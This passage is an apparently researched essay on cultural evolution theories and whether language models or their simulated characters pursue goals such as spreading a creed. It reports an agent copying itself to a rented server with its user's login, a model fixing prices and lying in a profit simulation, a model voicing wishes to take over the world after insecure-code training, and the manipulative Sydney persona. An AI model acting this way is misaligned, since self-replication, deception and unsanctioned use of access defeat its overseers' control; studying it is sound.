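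The philosopher Andrew Buskell complained instead that attraction theorists use the word "attractor" inconsistently. His *What are cultural attractors?* (2017) distinguished four meanings: a pattern in how individuals change what they learn, a form around which versions cluster, a form that is becoming more common, and a state in which a population settles. A form can be an attractor in one sense but not in another. In a model by Claidière and Sperber, each new generation learns how many cigarettes to smoke a day. Learners tend to shift what they learn towards 5 or 25, but they prefer to learn from people who smoke 10. Without that preference, the population clusters around 5 and 25. If the preference is strong enough, the population clusters around 10, even though the way people rebuild the habit doesn't favour that number.

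Claidière and colleagues define an attractor as any type whose share tends to increase. By that definition, version A of the saying is an attractor in the copying population, where nobody rebuilds anything. In the rebuilding population, if A starts at 99%, version B is the attractor until A has fallen to 75%. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) observed in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* that any directional change counts as attraction in this extended sense. A theory that broad can't be wrong about the direction of change, so it is better to keep the word "attraction" for a bias in how people rebuild what they learn.

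The defenders have a good answer to the charge of circularity when they can identify such a bias independently, as with the portraits, but they need new evidence for each case. In *Looking for Middle Ground in Cultural Attraction Theory*, Buskell objected that the theory offers a general framework and some well-developed case studies, but few tools for producing models or hypotheses between the two.

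### Stability without interests

If an attractor isn't a cause, it can't be an agent either. Sperber wrote in 1996 that an attractor is "not a material thing", and like an average, it has no interests. Attraction can still look like the pursuit of a goal. A population that reaches 75% A from any starting point seems to fit James's description of a fixed end with varying means. If a visiting preacher garbles a well-known prayer, the congregation will soon be saying it correctly again, which can make the prayer seem to correct itself.

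We can check this by changing the people who rebuild the saying. If their habits reversed, so that A became B with probability 0.3 and B became A with probability 0.1, version A's share would settle at 25% instead of 75%. Nothing would resist the change or look for another way back. Likewise, a congregation restores a prayer because its members remember it and care about the wording.

This weakens Dennett's suggestion that we ask how a custom benefits itself. Portraits with a direct gaze suit the people who look at them, which is enough to explain why they became more common. Some cultural items even help their rivals. Claidière and colleagues describe a two-party system in which support for either party leads other citizens to vote against it.

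The same approach can explain why groups of ideas stay together. Shamanism gives people a favourable interpretation of hallucinations, and the hallucinations seem to confirm the shaman's powers. Each makes the other more common, so they could form something like a memeplex even if people rebuilt both from scratch every time.

Sperber applied this way of thinking to a whole system of belief in a 1999 lecture, *Conceptual tools for a natural science of society and culture*. When he lived among the Dorzé of southern Ethiopia, they blamed most misfortunes on *gomé*, the breaking of a taboo. One childless man, Albazo, had recently become head of his household, but his mother still treated him like a child. Diviners examined the entrails of a sacrificed kid and announced that she had cursed him out of bitterness. She admitted to bad feelings and gave him a lamb to sacrifice. Sperber thought the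 diviners were easing a family conflict by turning vague anxieties into manageable problems. His account describes the family's worries, the diviners and the ritual without having to treat *gomé* as an agent with goals.

He thought that a scientific explanation should either break down large entities such as religions and ideologies into events of this kind or do without them. This challenges the idea of an egregore but doesn't refute it, because an animal can also be broken down into small events in its cells, and it still has goals. Kulveit would have to show that people's separate acts of rebuilding combine to pursue an end as flexibly as an animal does.

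Attraction theorists allow that selection sometimes matters. People learn some prayers by rote and copy chain letters word for word, so Dawkins's argument may work well for these. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd have also argued that selection can act among several strong attractors even when nobody copies exactly.

Rebuilding can produce what looks like an adaptation for spreading. Cognition and Culture's *Cumulative cultural evolution in the lab* describes an experiment in which people learned artificial languages passed on by earlier participants. The languages became easier to learn over time, and the experimenters described them as evolving to maximise their own transmissibility. But the same thing would happen, without anything trying to spread the languages, if learners forgot the awkward parts and filled the gaps with something more regular.

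### A language model as a rebuilder

A trained model rebuilds ideas more consistently than a human population does, because people have different memories and upbringings, while the model has the same biases in every conversation. Its output still varies somewhat with the context and the random choice of words.

If a thousand users each gave the model a different muddled summary of Stoicism and asked for a clear account, its answers would probably resemble one another more than the summaries did. The model would have supplied much of what was missing, so the resemblance wouldn't mean that Stoicism had survived in each summary. Likewise, when a persona reappears in a new conversation with a similar prompt, the weights may simply be producing a similar character again.

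Sperber's condition about the source of information is harder to apply to a model than to a person. If the Stoicism in a model's answer comes from its weights, the answer isn't a copy of the user's summary. But the model learned those weights from earlier writing about Stoicism, so the information does come from earlier instances of the doctrine, with thousands of them pooled together. Human colour vision, by contrast, doesn't come from anything people have said about red. Some human factors of attraction, such as literacy, are products of culture, but nearly all of a language model's are.

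This means a creed could help shape the system that later rebuilds it. If a model's answers enter its successor's training text, they may change how the successor rebuilds ideas, and so change the entries in the matrix from one generation to the next. Selection could then favor answers that are more likely to end up in training text. But the entries stay fixed within a single model's lifetime, so a pattern that keeps returning during that time shows only that the model is consistent.

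Models can also copy, as when an agent duplicates a file. Researchers have begun to measure attractors in chains of models to find out how much the models copy and how much they rebuild.

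## Dual inheritance theory: biased learners and variants that spread at their expense

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson started from the fact that people inherit both genes and culture. People get their genes from two parents at conception. They learn beliefs, skills and habits from parents, teachers, friends and strangers, and keep acquiring and replacing them all their lives. Because genes and culture are passed on differently, a belief or habit can spread even if it leads the people who hold it to have fewer children.

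Dual inheritance theory calls a learned belief or practice a cultural variant, a term that does not imply exact copying. In *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, Boyd and Richerson agree with Sperber that "ideas are not poured from one head into another", and they reject the picture of culture as an accumulation of gene-like memes. They keep a method from Darwin, which they compare to accounting in *Not By Genes Alone* (Richerson and Boyd 2005). Researchers record how common each variant is, record it again later, and attribute the change to particular causes.

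### What learners prefer

Many of those causes are transmission biases, which are learners' tendencies to adopt some variants more than others. In content bias, something about the variant itself attracts learners. The extra "s" in "Auld Lang Syne" is an example, if Dawkins guessed right. In prestige bias, learners imitate admired or successful people, and may pick up habits that didn't contribute to those people's success.

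*Cultural evolution of conformity and anticonformity* defines conformist bias as a learner's tendency to adopt the more common variant with a probability higher than that variant's share of the population. If 60% of a village says grace before meals, a conformist newcomer has a more than 60% chance of saying grace. A newcomer who imitates one villager at random has a 60% chance, so this kind of imitation isn't conformist.

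*Model 5*, an online tutorial, derives Boyd and Richerson's equation for this. Each learner meets three people at random. If all three agree, the learner adopts their variant. If two hold variant A and one holds B, the learner adopts A with probability 2/3 + D/3, and if only one holds A, with probability 1/3 − D/3. The number D measures conformity, from 0 for none to 1 for always following the majority. If *p* is A's share now, its share in the next generation is:

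p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With *p* at 0.6 and D at 0.5, the sum looks like this:

| Holders of A among the three | Chance of meeting such a group | Chance of adopting A | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 1 | 0.216 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5/6 | 0.360 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 1/6 | 0.048 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.624, so A's share rises from 60% to 62.4%. It passes 99% after twelve generations. If A had started at 40%, it would have fallen to 37.6% and eventually disappeared. The rebuilding population described earlier, by contrast, settled at 75% wherever it began.

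Under pure conformity, A's success depends only on how common it already is, whereas a replicator's own features are supposed to affect how often it is copied. When *p* is very small, the equation reduces to about p(1 − D), so with D at 0.5 a rare variant loses about half its share every generation. It could spread only if some other advantage more than doubled the number of copies it leaves. An established creed can therefore persist because people copy the majority, and a catchier rival may fail to spread.

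### Selection without accurate copying

Sperber and other anthropologists had argued that selection has little effect if people rebuild ideas, because the rebuilding swamps it. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, accepted that people rebuild ideas but used three mathematical models to show that the conclusion doesn't follow.

They needed a way to track selection and rebuilding together, and borrowed one from the geneticist George Price. Suppose *x* is a number that describes a person's idea, *w* is how likely others are to learn from that person, and Δ*x* is the change a learner makes while rebuilding the idea. Then, with bars for averages:

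w̄ Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) + E(w Δx)

The covariance is the part due to selection. It is positive if people with a higher *x* attract more learners, and zero if everyone is equally likely to be imitated. The other term is the average effect of rebuilding, which would be zero if copying were perfect. The equation doesn't require ideas to come in units.

In a real example, Young and Burke found that nearly all sharecropping contracts in Illinois give the landowner either half or two-thirds of the crop, though any fraction is possible and the land varies widely in quality. Henrich and Boyd suggested that simple ratios are easier to think about and remember, which would make them attractors. Let *x* be 0 for someone who considers an equal split fair and 1 for someone who favours two-thirds, with other views in between.

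In their simulation, 200 people start with views spread evenly from 0 to 1. A learner who observes a view above 0.6 adopts one halfway between it and 1, and a learner who observes a view below 0.6 adopts one halfway between it and 0. People with views nearest 1 are also 5% more likely to attract learners than people with views nearest 0. Since each round of learning halves the distance to one of these two attractors, very few intermediate views remain after about six rounds. About 40% of the population is then close to 1, which favours two-thirds, and 60% is close to 0, which favours an equal split. After that, learning barely changes the views being copied, so the 5% advantage determines which attractor prevails, even though this selection is only a tenth as strong as the attractors. The ratio of the two groups shifts by 5% a round, and two-thirds reaches 99% of the population after about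 a hundred rounds.

Henrich and Boyd are right that weak selection can determine the outcome when attractors are strong, but only where people rarely switch from one attractor to another. In the earlier example of a saying with two versions, people who heard B repeated it as A 30% of the time, and people who heard A repeated it as B 10% of the time. If B had a 5% advantage in that population, A would settle at about 74% instead of 75%. Whether people switch rarely enough for selection to determine the outcome has to be checked case by case.

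Their next model adds copying mistakes. Suppose a learner who observes someone with variant A mistakes it for B 20% of the time, and makes the opposite mistake equally often. Without conformity, the share of A in a community where everyone starts with it would fall to 80% in one generation, 68% in the next and 61% in the one after, and keep falling toward 50%. But if each learner observes ten people and adopts whatever most of them seem to hold, a learner in a community where everyone holds A ends up with B only about 2% of the time, because it takes several mistakes to produce a false majority. The population therefore preserves A quite well even though individuals still copy badly. When Henrich and Boyd also made holders of A twice as successful, and successful people more likely to attract learners, A spread readily.

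The remaining model concerns skills such as making canoes, and in it no one ever copies anything exactly. Everyone tries to imitate the best canoe-maker. A typical attempt falls short by an amount α, but attempts vary, by an amount β, and a few turn out better than the original by luck. The average skill of the population rises if the number of learners, *N*, satisfies:

N > e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is five times β, the population needs at least 84 learners. If the attempts varied twice as much, it would need only seven. Variation helps because it produces occasional improvements, which everyone then tries to imitate. Henrich used the same reasoning to explain why people in Tasmania lost technologies over the last 8,000 years, after their population shrank.

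This partly answers the worry that ideas change too fast for complicated tricks to accumulate. But learners in the model can tell which canoe is best, and it is less obvious what they would look for in a creed. Henrich and Boyd noted that with some religious beliefs, mistakes may be too large and too alike for improvements to build up.

Henrich and Boyd conceded to Sperber that people infer ideas instead of receiving them, that the inferences may be poor, and that innate expectations guide them. They added that half of the 38 models in the 1985 book already used continuous traits and allowed for any amount of error. But they rejected his conclusion that inaccurate copying makes selection unimportant. Their concessions weaken memetics more than their own theory, because Dawkins thought cumulative evolution needed replicators and their models have none. Sperber and Claidière continued the argument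 in *Defining and explaining culture* (2008), asking how much of transmission preserves information and how much constructs it.

The models show what could happen, but there is less evidence about what does happen. Richerson and Boyd admitted in 2005 that the strength of the various forces in actual cases was "scarcely known". Conformity is particularly hard to establish. Researchers have usually looked for an S-shaped curve relating how common a variant is to how often people adopt it, but *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* (2016) argues that such patterns can't establish conformity without information about how individuals chose.

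### How a harmful variant spreads

No one could work out alone how to build a kayak or a watch. Even John Harrison, who spent 37 years making clocks accurate enough for navigation at sea, relied on generations of earlier clockmakers. Boyd and Richerson argue that people benefit from this accumulated knowledge only if they are credulous, accepting most of what their society does without checking it. Credulous people also adopt harmful beliefs. More suspicion would help them reject some of these, but too much would make them reject useful knowledge as well.

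Prestige makes the problem worse when people learn from someone other than their parents. Suppose that a devotion to scholarship leaves people with 20% fewer children than average but makes them twice as likely to become teachers. If children learned such attitudes only from their parents, the devotion would shrink by a fifth every generation. If they take a fifth of them from teachers instead, then while scholars are rare, each leaves this many successors:

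0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.04

The devotion now spreads, although the scholars' genes become rarer. "Harmful" here means only harmful to reproduction, and the scholars may be happy. But a custom that makes its followers miserable can spread in the same way if it also puts them where others will imitate them.

Dawkins explained priestly celibacy in much the same way. Boyd and Richerson mention a group for whom celibacy failed, the Shakers. Celibacy gave this American sect no new members in place of the children it didn't have, and the sect couldn't attract enough recruits.

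The calculation for scholarship uses only facts about people: how many children they have, who becomes a teacher and whom the young listen to. Adding a term for a goal of scholarship itself wouldn't improve the prediction. If schools lost their influence, devotion to scholarship would decline and wouldn't seek a replacement for them, so by James's test it behaves like the iron filings.

Selection can still produce variants that exploit learners well. A creed that honours its preachers gives them prestige, which helps the creed spread. Boyd and Richerson think successful religions are adapted in ways that no founder understood, and they compare religious innovations to mutations because most fail. Their view is close to Dennett's idea of a free-floating rationale, and being adapted in this way does not make a doctrine an agent.

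Richerson and Boyd reserve the word "agents" for people, who choose which variants to adopt and set up institutions to influence what others adopt. But they don't think people control how their culture changes. Gandhi, for example, led a major political movement but couldn't persuade Hindus to reform the caste system. On their account, a culture can change in ways that neither people nor anything else intended.

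### Language models as biased learners

A language model also learns from others, and its biases can come from its training, its instructions or the way it chooses words. Predicting text needn't make it conformist. If 60% of writers use one spelling and 40% another, a model that has learned this perfectly gives the first spelling a probability of 0.6, which corresponds to D = 0. But if its developers set it always to write the most probable word, it will use the majority spelling every time. If a tenth of the next model's training text came from such a model, the majority's share would rise from 60% to 64%, even though nobody preferred that spelling. That is a bigger step than in the human example above.

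Developers can also introduce something like prestige bias by repeating encyclopedias and other trusted sources in the training text. They can add a content bias in post-training by rewarding answers that people like.

Content biases were the first of these that researchers tested in experiments. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, had an early version of ChatGPT summarise stories in chains, reusing material from studies of people. Like people, the model tended to keep details that were negative, threatening, social or consistent with gender stereotypes. That model is long obsolete, and its preferences presumably came from human writing, but the finding means that a variant well suited to human learners may also have an advantage with models.

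Ashery and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied what happens when models learn from each other. In each pair, both models chose a name from a list and received a reward if their choices matched. Each model remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole populations settled on one name. They settled on some names more often than chance would predict, even when individual models had shown no preference at the start. A small group that stuck to a different name could also convert the rest if it was large enough.

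In the conformist equation, two equally common variants are equally likely to win, so a consistent winner suggests that some other bias affected the models' choices once they had a history to respond to. None of this requires the winning name to do anything. The rewards also make it difficult to call the result conformity in the strict sense, because a model that repeats whatever worked last time will help produce a convention without responding to which name is most common.

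Learning rules are easier to change in models than in people. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which ten models passed stories around for ten generations. Each model received its neighbours' stories with an instruction, such as to repeat them, combine two of them or make something as different as possible. The experimenters measured how many distinctive words the stories shared. The stories grew more alike except under the instruction to be different. They did so fastest when every model could read all the others' stories, and more slowly when the models were arranged in a circle and read only their neighbours'.

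Perez and colleagues also told some models that they were creative and others that they were not. A population with equal numbers of each behaved more like the all-creative population than the uncreative one, so the average personality did not predict the outcome well. The team ran each condition only five times and presented the results as preliminary. But the experiment shows that a user can directly set a model's transmission biases, which researchers can only try to infer in people.

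Henrich and Boyd's results don't all carry over to such populations. Their conformists correct errors because the mistakes are independent, so a learner who misjudges one neighbour may judge the next correctly. A model that systematically misreads a doctrine will misread it in all ten examples, and the majority will be wrong too. People also make systematic mistakes, but theirs vary more than those of a thousand copies of one model. In the canoe-making equation, this lack of variation means a small β, so more learners are needed, but adding copies does little to help. Populations that mix different models, or models and people, should be better at accumulating both improvements and tricks that help a pattern spread.

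### People and models together

A trait that a model's developers dislike might still spread to other models, roughly as harmful customs spread among people. The developers are unlikely to preserve the trait when they build a successor, which is something like the model's offspring. But other developers train on public text, which may describe the trait at length.

The standard example is Sydney, a volatile and manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) recounts how users set out to elicit it and their conversations soon filled news articles and social media posts, which were likely to end up in training text. Researchers then found it easy to prompt other companies' models into behaving like Sydney. Sahoo concludes that the AI training loop, not people, spread the persona.

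That goes beyond the evidence. People elicited Sydney, wrote about it and prompted later models to imitate it. Those models may have learned the persona from the coverage or rebuilt it from older stories about unstable machines. Researchers could test this by comparing models trained before and after the coverage, or by training two models that differ only in whether they saw it. Showing that the coverage was responsible would establish descent but not selection.

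Sahoo cites Boyd and Richerson for the view that variants "compete, replicate, and are selected", but their theory doesn't require replication. Sahoo's main concern is that AI systems will displace people from making, selecting and discussing culture, until culture no longer serves human interests and people can't tell. Sahoo calls this memetic capture. In this account, the AI systems are the agents, and the variants are what they produce and select.

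To detect memetic capture, Sahoo proposes an index that averages four quantities, using weights chosen by each jurisdiction: the share of popular works that people create, the share of distribution decisions they make, how much they interact with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse AI's cultural output is. The index could usefully measure human influence, but it wouldn't test the evolutionary assumptions behind it. If AI wrote every popular song, the index would fall by the same amount whether the songs descended from one another or a model had composed each one from scratch.

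*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) treats cognition as a matter of degree and places cells, brains, artificial agents and pairings of people with AI on conceptual maps to compare them. A person and a chatbot that learn from each other can form what the paper calls a "humanbot", a tightly coupled pair in which each remains a distinct agent. The map of the simplest systems, which lack neurons, shows only their relative positions and has no measured scale.

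Solé and colleagues give an example of how easily an outcome can look intended. A slime mould in a maze with food at several points ends up connecting them by short, efficient paths. They explain that its tubes grow where the flow is strong and the walls limit where they can go. Together these produce a solution that "appears to be aimed", although the mould doesn't compute the best route. The misspelled slogan that outlasts a website's ban is similar, but unlike the slime mould, it isn't alive and doesn't respond to its surroundings.

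## Two rival views: agency in simulated characters, or only statistics

In dual inheritance theory, people choose which cultural patterns to adopt and pass on. But when a language model writes a sermon, no person picks the words. On one view, the model is simulating a preacher, and if anything in the exchange has goals, it is the simulated preacher. On the other, the model is a statistical summary of many sermons and has no goals. The two views disagree about whether a model contains anything that could pursue the spread of the sermon's creed, but neither treats the creed itself as an agent.

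### From authors to characters

People write because they believe things and want things. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Jacob Andreas (2022) argued that a model trained to predict their text sometimes infers, roughly and in part, what the writer believes, wants and intends, and that these inferences affect what the model writes.

Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe both sets, contradictions included. Each article is unsigned and lists ten things its author believes. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 of these articles and had it write more. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, 31% of the new articles were consistent with an A author and 33% with a B author. The other 36% could only have come from an author who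 believes everything. A simple classifier, given the model's activations at the fifth token (piece of text), correctly identified an article's type of author 98% of the time. When Andreas started the model in the average state that A articles produce, it wrote as an A author 89% of the time.

That 98% may be close to the best possible. Suppose that A and B are equally long and share no statements, and that each token is one statement. An author who believes everything then draws from A half the time. If an article opens with *n* statements from A, the chance that an A author wrote it is 2<sup>*n*</sup>/(2<sup>*n*</sup> + 1), which is two-thirds after one statement and 97% after five. One in sixteen of the authors who believe everything will draw their first five statements from the same set. Even an ideal reader would misjudge these authors, who make up about 2% of all authors.

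The model as a whole believes neither A nor B, and it takes on an author's beliefs only once an article is under way. Andreas found signs of the same thing in models trained on real text. Radford and colleagues had trained one on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings, and a single unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was good or bad. By fixing that unit at a high or low value, they controlled whether the model wrote praise or complaints about the product. Lin and colleagues asked models questions that people on the internet usually get wrong. Introducing the models' replies as the work of a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful ones from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%, though neither prompt contained the correct answers.

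Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by a writer known as Janus, gave this picture its usual name. According to Janus, earlier writers on AI safety had expected to choose between an agent that pursues a goal unaided, a genie that follows orders and an oracle that answers questions. Janus thought GPT was none of these and compared it to the laws of physics, which govern both people, who have goals, and rocks, which don't. GPT can likewise simulate things with or without goals.

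Some readers objected at once. A commenter on *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* recalled that Habryka had called the core thesis wrong and that Turner had warned that talk of simulation often gives people a false sense of understanding. Turner had a point, because "it is simulating a preacher" can redescribe a sermon without explaining it.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops the idea with a game of twenty questions. A user asks a model to think of an object, asks questions about it, and finally asks what it was. If the user regenerates that last answer, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it never chose one. Shanahan and colleagues think that characters work in the same way. Many of them fit the opening of a conversation, and each new sentence rules some out. In their view,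 the model has no true self, so a user who gets a polite assistant to make threats hasn't exposed one. The characters can appear to have goals, but the simulator has "no agency of its own, not even in a degraded sense".

They were describing models before post-training, and they acknowledged that the distinction between the simulator and its characters might start to break down afterwards.

### Selecting the Assistant

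Anthropic's 2026 account, by Marks and colleagues, extends the idea to post-trained models. It holds that pre-training gives a model a range of possible characters for the Assistant, some more probable than others. Each post-training example then serves as evidence, raising the probability of characters who would have given that answer and lowering the probability of the others. Post-training still leaves a range of characters, which the conversation narrows further, so the Assistant may differ between contexts. On this account, one predicts what the system will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

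This explains some otherwise puzzling results. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple requests, and it began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. But when other researchers changed the training prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the model didn't begin to express such wishes.

The user's request matters because it changes how much a flaw reveals about the Assistant's character. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is honest rather than malicious, and a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as an honest one to slip an unrequested flaw into a program. One training example of such a flaw brings the odds to 99 to 10, and a second brings them to 99 to 100, so malice becomes slightly more likely than honesty. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it, so the odds stay at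 99 to 1. Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to treat all post-training as updating of this kind, but the calculation conveys the idea.

An ideology could enter a model the same way. If the people who use a sect's vocabulary mostly hold its doctrines, training a model on that vocabulary could make the model more likely to simulate a character who holds them too.

On this view, an ideology acts only as a believer's convictions do. A missionary's faith explains why she learns the local language, but she is the one who learns it. One model can play the missionary, a curate with doubts and a historian of religion, drawing on the same knowledge of the doctrine for all three, but only the missionary will look for converts. If the creed spreads, it does so because of her aims and because someone chose to have the model play her.

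### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all the goal-directed behaviour in an AI system. They describe two extremes. On the "operating system" view, the model only runs the simulation. On the "shoggoth" view, named after an alien monster, the model has inscrutable goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.

An intermediate case matters more here. If developers reward a model for keeping users talking, it might develop a simple mechanism, which Marks and colleagues call a router, that switches to whichever character is holding the user's attention. Users would stay longer even though no character was trying to keep them. A creed could also spread this way if the characters who preach it happened to be the most engaging. But the aim of keeping users talking would come from the developers' reward, and the router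 would drop the creed as soon as users got bored with it.

One experiment suggests that post-training changes something outside the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to flip a coin. Heads meant a dice problem, a kind of task the Assistant likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, it consistently favoured whichever result led to the preferred task, whereas the same model before post-training typically favoured the two results about equally.

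The Assistant isn't speaking in that experiment, so its preferences shouldn't matter if the model is a neutral simulator. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, or that the model has learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. Alternatively, the model itself may have acquired the preferences. Shanahan and colleagues' worry about post-training seems justified, whichever explanation is right.

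### When a text file defines the character

Agents that run on OpenClaw reduce the apparent difference between a character that exists only while a model is writing and a creed that people can print and hand on. OpenClaw is an open-source framework that became popular in early 2026 and lets a language model carry out long tasks on a computer. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from March 2026, points out that everything distinctive about such an agent fits into text files of about 50 kilobytes, roughly the length of a long essay. Anyone can download the framework, and the agent can switch from one company's model to another's.

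The post gives a harmless example. Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to a rented server. While she sleeps, it uses her login to set up the server, installs the framework, copies its personality files and starts a second BobClaw with the same character and aims. The author thought the models of the time could easily do this. Copying a model's weights would be much harder, partly because they take up about a million times as much space.

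If agents did this without supervision, the author expects that each would look for ways around obstacles to its goals, while selection would favour agents whose files changed in ways that made them better at spreading. An agent of this sort could both copy itself and adapt its plans. Ordinary memes and chatbot personas need people to pass them on, and computer viruses copy themselves but can't adapt their plans.

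The personality file is the hardest case for the view that only characters have goals. It is a replicator even in the narrow sense, and when a model runs it, the result is a character that can try different ways of reaching its goals. If the file contains little except a creed and a wish to see it spread, anyone who copies the text copies both the idea and a character who believes it.

A defender can reply that the file, like the joke beside the photocopier, does nothing by itself. It needs a model that has learned from human writing what a person with those convictions would do next. The file would then be to the agent as genes are to a mouse. But that means the creed helps determine what the agent is, a bigger role than a doctrine has in a historian's notes.

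Replacing the creed in the file with its opposite, while leaving the instruction to keep running unchanged, should show how much the creed contributes. If the agent copied itself just as readily, the original creed had been copied along with the file without causing the copying. If the agent stopped copying itself, the creed had been giving it its goal, as a believer's convictions do.

The personality file also affects what a character might try to save. Shanahan and colleagues asked what a chatbot playing someone afraid of death would protect, since it has no body. It might be the servers, the program running for all users, or the state of one conversation, which somebody could restore later. For an agent like BobClaw, the obvious candidate is the personality file. A character that identifies with its file would regard copying the text as survival, so it would preserve itself by the same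 act that spreads an idea.

Other characters may be too unstable to have lasting convictions. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026) reports that the personas of recent assistants such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are less coherent than those of older ones, even though the models are more capable. The older assistants wrote in a generic, templated way. The newer ones' writing varies more and changes direction suddenly, and nostalgebraist thinks their personalities do too.

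If so, a conviction that testers find in one conversation may be missing from the next. Marks and colleagues can accept this, because they claim only that there is a range of Assistants. But models have become better at long tasks as their characters have loosened, which we wouldn't expect if pursuing a goal depended on having a coherent character. Perhaps a model's voice can change while its aims stay the same, as when someone trying to buy a house writes very differently to his bank and his sister. Or perhaps something other than the character keeps the model on task. To find out, researchers would have to measure whether an assistant's aims vary as much as its voice.

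### Models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) think the search for an agent is a mistake. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know. A price summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a trader can act on it without meeting them. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. People have always used invented characters to pass on information, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

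The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, makes the case more bluntly in his own *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). He describes a language model as a probability model trained to reproduce the distribution of text in its corpus. A prompt picks out part of that distribution, and the output is a sample from it. When a prompt is new, the model relies on contexts it treats as similar, which statisticians call smoothing. Telling a model to be an agent produces the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent, which Shalizi insists is different from being one. He denies that models have goals even in the way a thermostat does. In a footnote he allows one exception, half in jest: a model left to write forever would drift towards its long-run average output, so its goal might be to forget the prompt.

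On the statistical view, a learned ideology is a pattern in which some words make others more likely. The best argument for this view is that it needs fewer assumptions. If a user asks what a Marxist would say about rent, the model produces the sort of thing Marxists write about rent, because its developers trained it to do that. Assuming that Marxism also has a goal of being heard doesn't help predict the model's next word.

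The argument also covers cases where a doctrine seems to think for itself. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi imagine models serving as "ideological oracles". Such a model might explain in detail how China's "dual circulation" economic strategy applies to ball-bearing factories, even though no senior official had written about them. It would be extending patterns in what officials had written about other industries. Farrell and Shalizi add that the model might give quite different answers depending on how people worded their questions. That variation would be easier to explain if the model were a summary of many writers than if the doctrine had a will of its own.

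### Does prediction exclude goals?

The two views can be read as descriptions of the same equation. If *a* stands for each type of writer who might have produced a text, then:

P(next word | context) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> P(*a* | context) × P(next word | *a*, context)

Shalizi describes the left side of the equation, the probability of the next word. Andreas describes the right side, where the model first infers who is probably writing and then predicts what that writer would put next. The rules of probability make the two sides equal however we group the writers, so the equation can't show that a model calculates the right side. In the encyclopedia, under the same assumptions as before, an article that opens with a statement from A continues with another from A five times out of six. Andreas would get this by adding 2/3 × 1 for the A authors to 1/3 × 1/2 for the authors who believe everything.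 But anyone could also get it by counting articles, without considering who wrote them.

Counting fails when nobody has written anything similar. Andreas's example is a text that begins to set out the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to infer what else such a person believes. Shalizi would say the model smooths over similar contexts, but this text resembles a gardening manual in vocabulary and an animal-rights pamphlet in outlook. A model that groups texts by outlook is representing the writer's outlook, even if we call the process smoothing. The review-writing model did something like this, and changing its representation changed the reviews it generated.

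So predicting ideological text may require a model to represent what a believer wants. This is the best reply to the argument from economy, though representing a goal is different from having one. A detective can predict a burglar's next move without committing a burglary. But a model with tools carries out the move it has predicted, sees the result and predicts the next one. If it accurately predicts what a determined missionary would do after a rebuff, it will do the same. Shanahan and colleagues conceded that once role-play has real effects, the distinction between pretending to act for oneself and really doing so starts to look moot.

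Shalizi's remark about thermostats fits a model that writes one paragraph and stops, but it is much less convincing for a model that acts repeatedly and responds to the results. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise a business's profits, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. Each message was no doubt a probable continuation of the text before it, just as each move of Dennett's chess computer was the result of electric currents. The currents didn't make it wrong to expect the computer to play the best move. Some philosophers, though, think that whether a thing has goals depends partly on who is observing it.

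"Reproducing the distribution of the training text" is also an incomplete description of what a model does after post-training. Shalizi acknowledges that human feedback moves a model away from that distribution, and Farrell and colleagues count the feedback as another way of giving it human judgment. But training that rewards results can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human examples. Marks and colleagues point to networks that started from random weights and learned to play superhuman chess and Go. These networks had no human games to summarise or characters to imitate, so they are hard to explain if either view is meant as a general account of where goals come from.

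In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi answer that a finished language model isn't an optimiser, although an optimiser adjusted its weights. They cite research by Hägele and colleagues in which models increasingly became "hot messes" the longer they reasoned. If that is typical, a model may be poorly suited to any long campaign, including one on behalf of a creed, but it could still have goals that last for the length of a task.

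### Evidence that would count against each view

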